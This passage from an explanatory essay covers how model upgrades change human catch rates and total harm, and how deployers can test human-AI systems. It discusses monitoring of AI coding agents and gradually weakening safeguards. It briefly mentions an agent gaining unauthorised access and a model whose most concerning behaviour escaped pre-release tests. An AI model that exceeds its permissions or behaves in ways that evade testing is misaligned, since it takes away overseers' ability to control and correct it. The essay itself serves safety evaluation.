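Even among warning systems, the effects on drivers can differ. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* reports that drivers with blind-spot detection sped about 9% less often than drivers without it, while those with lane-departure and forward-collision warnings sped about 5% more often. Both differences grew over time. This is a second-hand account, and the differences may partly reflect who buys which features. If the account is right, some of the features that reduced accidents in Texas did so despite making people speed somewhat more often.

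### When a better model makes a system safer

On average, better models seem to make systems safer. People gained more from stronger AI in the 2024 review, ChatBench workers were right more often with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama, and emergency braking has prevented more crashes as it has improved. Failures also attract researchers and reporters, so these eight cases are weak evidence of how often failures happen.

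The opposing view is that the exceptions cluster where errors are rare, severe and hard to see, so averages from ordinary tasks miss them. In the experiment on hotel reviews and birds, the AI was wrong in 27% of cases, so people had plenty of chances to notice its errors. Rare disasters are hard to study even with a lot of data. Maheshri and colleagues had nine years of records for a whole state, but their estimate for fatal multi-vehicle accidents ranges from 22% fewer to 28% more.

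Which view is right depends partly on what share of errors reviewers caught before the model improved. If they then stop checking altogether, each use is still safer as long as the model's error rate fell by a larger percentage than that share. A cut of more than 20% is enough if reviewers caught 20% of errors, but if they caught 99.9%, the cut has to be more than 99.9%.

Invented references are a case where this helps to narrow down a cause. Moderators at arXiv caught about 21% of them, so even if they had stopped catching any, that would have offset only a 21% cut in the models' error rate. The rate fell by about 75% between the two small OpenAI models that Naser tested. Worse moderation alone therefore can't explain why invented references became more common while models improved that much. Wider use of the models might explain it, as might authors no longer checking their own references.

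Better models should therefore make systems safer where people weren't catching many errors anyway, or where they soon find out about errors and suffer the consequences themselves. It also helps if the AI checks a person's work, as emergency braking does, instead of the person checking the AI. For total harm to fall, uncaught errors per use must also fall faster than the number of uses and the harm per error together grow, unless the new uses replace something more dangerous.

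A better model is most likely to make a system less safe where safety used to depend on people catching nearly every error. The risk is greatest when the remaining errors are severe, because a few more missed errors can outweigh many successes. Supervised driving and the supervision of AI agents with wide permissions both fit this description. In these areas a better model score is weak evidence of a safer system, though it is reasonable evidence for most everyday uses.

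Reduced checking stops being dangerous once a model is safe enough without any checking. Waymo's cars appear to have reached that point in the areas where they operate. Jurkovic and colleagues' review suggests that Anthropic can't yet show the same for AI agents with wide permissions.

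## Testing the system as well as the model

To find out whether an upgrade reduces harm, a developer or deployer has to measure the catch rate, exposure and severity as well as the error rate, ideally both before and after release. Most of the methods come from older fields such as aviation safety.

### Listing what could go wrong

Someone first has to decide which harms to look for. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of doing this for accidents in which no component fails. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. A soft touchdown and a crosswind kept switches on the wheels from registering the landing, so the thrust reversers, which slow the plane, wouldn't deploy. Assuming the reversers had deployed, the pilots raised engine power to stop sooner, which drove the plane into an embankment.

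*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the four steps of STPA to a Dutch tool that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table adapts this example to a hypothetical upgrade.

| Step | Result for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them | A baby could die if the tool gives a misleading picture of the risk |
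| Map who controls what, and what feedback they get | The doctor orders tests and treatment, partly in response to the tool's alarms |
| Find actions or delays that would be unsafe | The doctor orders tests too late |
| Work out why they might happen | The new version gives fewer false alarms, so doctors come to trust its silence, and then it misses an infection |

A test of the tool alone would count the missed infection but not the doctor's delay. Rismani and colleagues add that retraining, updates or wider use can outpace a system's safeguards, a cause that STPA doesn't usually consider. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) recommends looking for missing or unclear feedback, wrong beliefs about how the system behaves, and faulty instructions.

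In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study an AI coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on real companies' public documents. They found that an upgrade can change the agent overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the previous version. As people use the agent more, the same reviewers have more of its code to check. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation of its code, so they may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

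These are possibilities, not findings about any company. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank them because they had no data on how often each one occurs, and other analysts might have listed different ones. A developer can use a hazard analysis to decide what to measure, but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

### Testing people and the model together

The most direct test is to randomly assign people to work alone, with the old model, or with the new model, at their normal pace and workload. The test should last long enough for habits to form, since drivers using partial automation became much less attentive over a month.

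Running such a trial for every upgrade would be slow. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a faster method for yes-or-no decisions. They showed people an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true and measured how often people judged the statement correctly at each level of AI confidence. They used those figures to predict how accurate people would be under five other arrangements, such as letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about. In a second experiment, all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

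The same method could predict the effect of an upgrade. In this invented example, a better AI is confident more often.

| AI's confidence | How often people are right when they see it | Share of cases, old AI | Share of cases, new AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 75% | 40% | 30% |
| 98% | 88% | 20% | 50% |

If the AI's confidence matches how often it is right, its accuracy rises from 71.6% to 83.0%. The accuracy of people using its help rises only about half as much, from 73.6% to 79.5%.

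The method assumes that people's accuracy at a given level of AI confidence doesn't depend on how often they see that level. If people grow careless as confident answers become more common, the prediction will be too optimistic. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on accuracy. An online fact-checking experiment can't show whether accuracy would hold up after months of work with a model that is almost always right.

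### Updates that move the errors

A more accurate update can also hurt a human-AI team by making mistakes where users have learned to trust the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors for those patients, and the doctor doesn't know to check for them.

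Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors were all on one kind of object, such as blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some teams. These teams did better if the update introduced no new errors, but they did worse than teams without the update if it introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously classified correctly.

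A worker who knew exactly when to trust the old Marvin would earn $3.20 per hundred objects. Suppose the new Marvin makes 5 of its 15 errors on objects where the worker has learned to trust it. If the worker's habits don't change, earnings fall to $2.20 (75 × 4 cents − 5 × 16 cents), even though Marvin is now more accurate. Workers in the experiment adapted after a while, so the loss was temporary, but frequent updates could keep causing it.

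To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

The compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the updated model also gets right, so it is 1 if the update introduces no new errors. Retraining a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 cases instead of 200 made it better overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning it was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

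A high score can still be misleading. If a₀ is the old model's accuracy and e₁ is the new model's error rate, then

share of the new model's errors that are new = a₀ × (1 − C) / e₁

If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, a compatibility score of 98% means that 36% of the remaining errors are new, and a score of 94.4% means that all of them are. Developers should therefore report the share of errors that are new as well as the score.

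Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies five updates to small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, and the new ones failed on 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that an answer had got worse, but none worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This can backfire because the new model would have correctly answered some of the questions that the old one gets wrong.

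### Planting known errors

A deployer can't calculate the catch rate from ordinary records, because those records omit errors that everyone missed. Auditors could recheck finished work, but real errors may be too rare to give a useful estimate. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that the patient had never received. Five of six doctors removed it. If their decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to almost 100%.

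The deployer can instead slip known errors into reviewers' normal work and count how many they find. To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, requires about

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / d²

planted errors. This is largest when c is 50%, where a margin of 5 points takes about 384. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If a few reviewers do most of the checking, the test needs more, because one person's results aren't independent of each other.

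Detecting a large change takes fewer planted errors. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate from 10% to 5% while the catch rate falls from 70% to 45%. Planting about 60 errors with each version gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the catch rate. The share of uses that end in an uncaught error would change only from 3% to 2.75%, and detecting that change would require auditing about 70,000 pieces of finished work for each version.

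The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, including omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. An average catch rate can hide this, so it is better to report a separate rate for each type and severity of error.

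Planting errors also makes reviewers more alert. If real errors occur in 0.1% of items and the deployer plants errors in another 2%, errors become about 21 times as common. The measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues, which is a reason not to stop. Staff should know that errors are being planted, and the deployer has to remove any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone.

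### Separating the cases the model gets wrong

A trial in which people work with the model can show the same thing if it reports results separately for cases the model gets right and wrong by itself. Without that split, Shi and colleagues would have missed that reviewers corrected fewer of the model's errors. The trial should also report how often people changed correct answers to wrong ones, and count abstentions separately so that a model doesn't gain by guessing.

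*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) proposes measuring how often the person and the AI both miss a hazard. It responds to a study that called AI models unsafe for laboratories because they identified less than 70% of hazards. Such a model could still be useful as a second check. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, Radpour calculates that both will miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of them.

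The proposal measures the right thing, but the 6% assumes that their misses are independent. When the person and the AI have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the earlier formula for the share that both miss becomes

m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

| Correlation | Hazards both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% |
| 0.4 | 13.3% |
| 0.6 | 17.0% |
| 0.76 (the highest possible here) | 20.0% |

The two middle rows use the approximate correlations from Shi and colleagues' study, first for people working unaided and then for people who had seen the model's suggestions. The study did not test laboratory hazards, so the figures are only a rough guide. At a correlation of 0.4 the AI prevents a third of the misses, but at 0.6 it prevents only 15%.

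Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but argues that human and AI errors will be largely uncorrelated if the AI only advises. The paper gives no measurements to support this. Its calculation also leaves out whether people act on warnings. If people ignored half of the AI's correct warnings about hazards they had overlooked, they would miss 13% of hazards even if the errors were independent.

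A trial can measure the joint miss rate directly, without assuming a correlation. If people act on all the AI's correct warnings, the joint miss rate is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the share of the hazards it misses that people using it also miss. In the mammography experiment described earlier, readers found only 39% of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. If laboratory staff also missed 61% of the hazards their AI missed, the joint miss rate would be 0.3 × 0.61, or about 18%.

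### Working out a release decision

The developer or deployer now needs to forecast exposure. They can start with how much it grew after earlier upgrades, and ask users which new tasks or permissions they would give the model. The forecast also affects the estimated catch rate, because reviewers with 2,500 hours in total can spend 90 seconds on each of 100,000 outputs but only 60 seconds on each of 150,000.

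Suppose the measurements and the forecast are as follows.

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 45% |
| Uncaught errors per use | 3.0% | 2.75% |
| Uncaught errors | 3,000 | 4,125 |

Each use of the new model is slightly safer, but the total number of uncaught errors rises by 1,125. To bring the total back to 3,000, reviewers would have to catch 60% of errors, or the company would have to limit the model to about 109,000 uses.

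But the right decision also depends on what would happen to the other 50,000 tasks without the new model. The company can keep the current model, use the new one only for the existing 100,000 tasks, or use it for all 150,000. The table gives the total uncaught errors in each case.

| If the extra tasks would otherwise be | Keep current model | New model, existing tasks only | New model, all tasks |
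|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | 3,000 | 2,750 | 4,125 |
| Done by people with 1% uncaught errors | 3,500 | 3,250 | 4,125 |
| Done by people with 6% uncaught errors | 6,000 | 5,750 | 4,125 |

If people would otherwise do the extra tasks with 6% uncaught errors, the fair comparison is 6,000 uncaught errors against 4,125, and using the new model for everything is safest. If specialists would do them with 1% uncaught errors, the company should upgrade but leave those tasks to the specialists. The new model is safer for the extra tasks only when the people who would otherwise do them have a rate of uncaught errors above the model's 2.75%. If nobody would do the extra tasks, the company has to weigh 1,375 new uncaught errors against the value of the work.

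The increase in total uncaught errors is more certain than the improvement in safety per use. If the company estimated the new catch rate from 384 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 50%. The new model would then leave between 3,750 and 4,500 errors uncaught, more than the previous 3,000 in either case. But at 40%, each use would be no safer than before. The small advantage per use would also disappear if the average uncaught error became about 9% more harmful, so the company should compare the severity of the errors each model misses before claiming that each use is safer.

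### Releasing in stages

A developer can use a staged release to check the forecast while few people depend on the new model. The developer could start with some existing users and the same tasks and permissions as before, then add users, and widen permissions last. If everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused a problem. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend automating only low-risk actions, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification of high-risk ones. A control outside the model should enforce these limits.

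The developer and deployer should agree in advance on what would make them stop. In the worked example, they could base their response on the catch rate for planted errors.

| Catch rate at 150,000 uses | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | Fewer uncaught errors in total | Continue |
| 40% to 60% | Each use is safer, but the total is higher | Limit use, unless the extra uses replace something riskier |
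| Below 40% | Each use is less safe than before | Improve the checking or go back to the old model |

Rare, severe failures need a separate rule, because several would have to happen before anyone could estimate their rate reliably. A single case of an agent gaining unauthorised access could be enough to suspend the permission involved until someone has investigated. Monitoring also has to continue after the first stage, since Anthropic's quick tests of Claude Mythos Preview missed its most concerning behaviour.

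Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the AI's activity is monitored, how long it takes to act on an alert, how the volume of AI-written code compares with reviewers' capacity, and how many exceptions to the permission rules have built up. Any of these could get worse before an incident happens. They also found that the companies' published documents name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can reduce it. A rollback rule is of little use if nobody has the authority to apply it, though companies may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly.

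Going back to an old model doesn't restore the old system. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements, but going back lost 21.8% of the new model's. Reviewers may also continue to check less carefully after a rollback. In the worked example, if they still caught only 45% of errors, 5.5% of uses would end in an uncaught error, compared with 2.75% before the rollback. The company should therefore warn reviewers about the change, and may need to reduce use of the system until they are checking carefully again.

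### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

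Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Developers must collect data on how their systems perform after release and report serious incidents.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

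The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate. A company could teach reviewers about automation bias and give them a stop button without measuring how many errors they catch. Awareness of the bias alone may not help much, since wrong suggestions misled even the trained physicians in the trial described earlier.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so the maker can update its AI without a new application each time. FDA guidance says the plan should describe the changes, how the maker will test and introduce them, and their expected benefits and risks. This resembles a release rule agreed in advance, but it works only if the tests cover the whole system, including the doctors who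 use the AI. An update could pass every test of the algorithm and still lower those doctors' catch rate.

In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for medical machine learning, one of which is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model. The principles aren't binding, and neither they nor the FDA's rules cover coding agents or most uses of general chatbots.

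### Is this practical?

Testing people takes much more effort than running a model on a set of questions, but the effort can be modest compared with the work being checked. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note. At that speed, reviewing 384 notes with planted errors would take about 29 hours, although writing realistic errors would take more time. Agarwal and colleagues' method could also let a developer reuse one experiment for several upgrades. Even this much testing would be excessive for a tool that suggests film titles, but it seems a small effort for an agent that can change a hospital's records.

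A more serious objection is that pilots can be unrepresentative. Volunteers may be unusually careful, they know someone is watching, and the developer may give them easier tasks. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing AI for patients' messages on a separate platform before connecting it to live records. That protects patients, but reviewers on a test platform don't have a full inbox or face real consequences. Planting errors in ordinary work and choosing pilot users at random both help. But a pilot's catch rate will probably still be higher than the rate in normal use, so a company that only just passes its threshold should assume it has failed.

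People's behaviour will also keep changing after the pilot ends. Carlucci and colleagues describe how several safeguards could weaken together over months as managers grant exceptions to permissions, engineers delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more work. Each decision looks reasonable but reduces the chance of catching an error. A single test before release can't detect this, so the deployer has to repeat the planted-error tests and treat a falling catch rate as an incident, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

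Developers often can't see how their customers use a model, partly for good privacy reasons, but the two can divide the work. The developer can measure error rates by type, publish the compatibility score, supply examples of real errors for customers to plant, and keep the old version available for a while. The customer can measure its own catch rate and exposure, and report totals without revealing individual cases. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary figures and give sensitive details to an auditor in confidence.

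This arrangement works best for large customers. A small business that uses a model through someone else's software is unlikely to plant errors or keep an exposure forecast, and a person using a chatbot at home certainly won't. A chatbot's developer usually runs the app itself, so it can count uses and investigate complaints, but it can't see whether someone checked an answer before acting on it. The catch rate for those users will have to come from separate studies, and developers should be cautious about assuming it is high.
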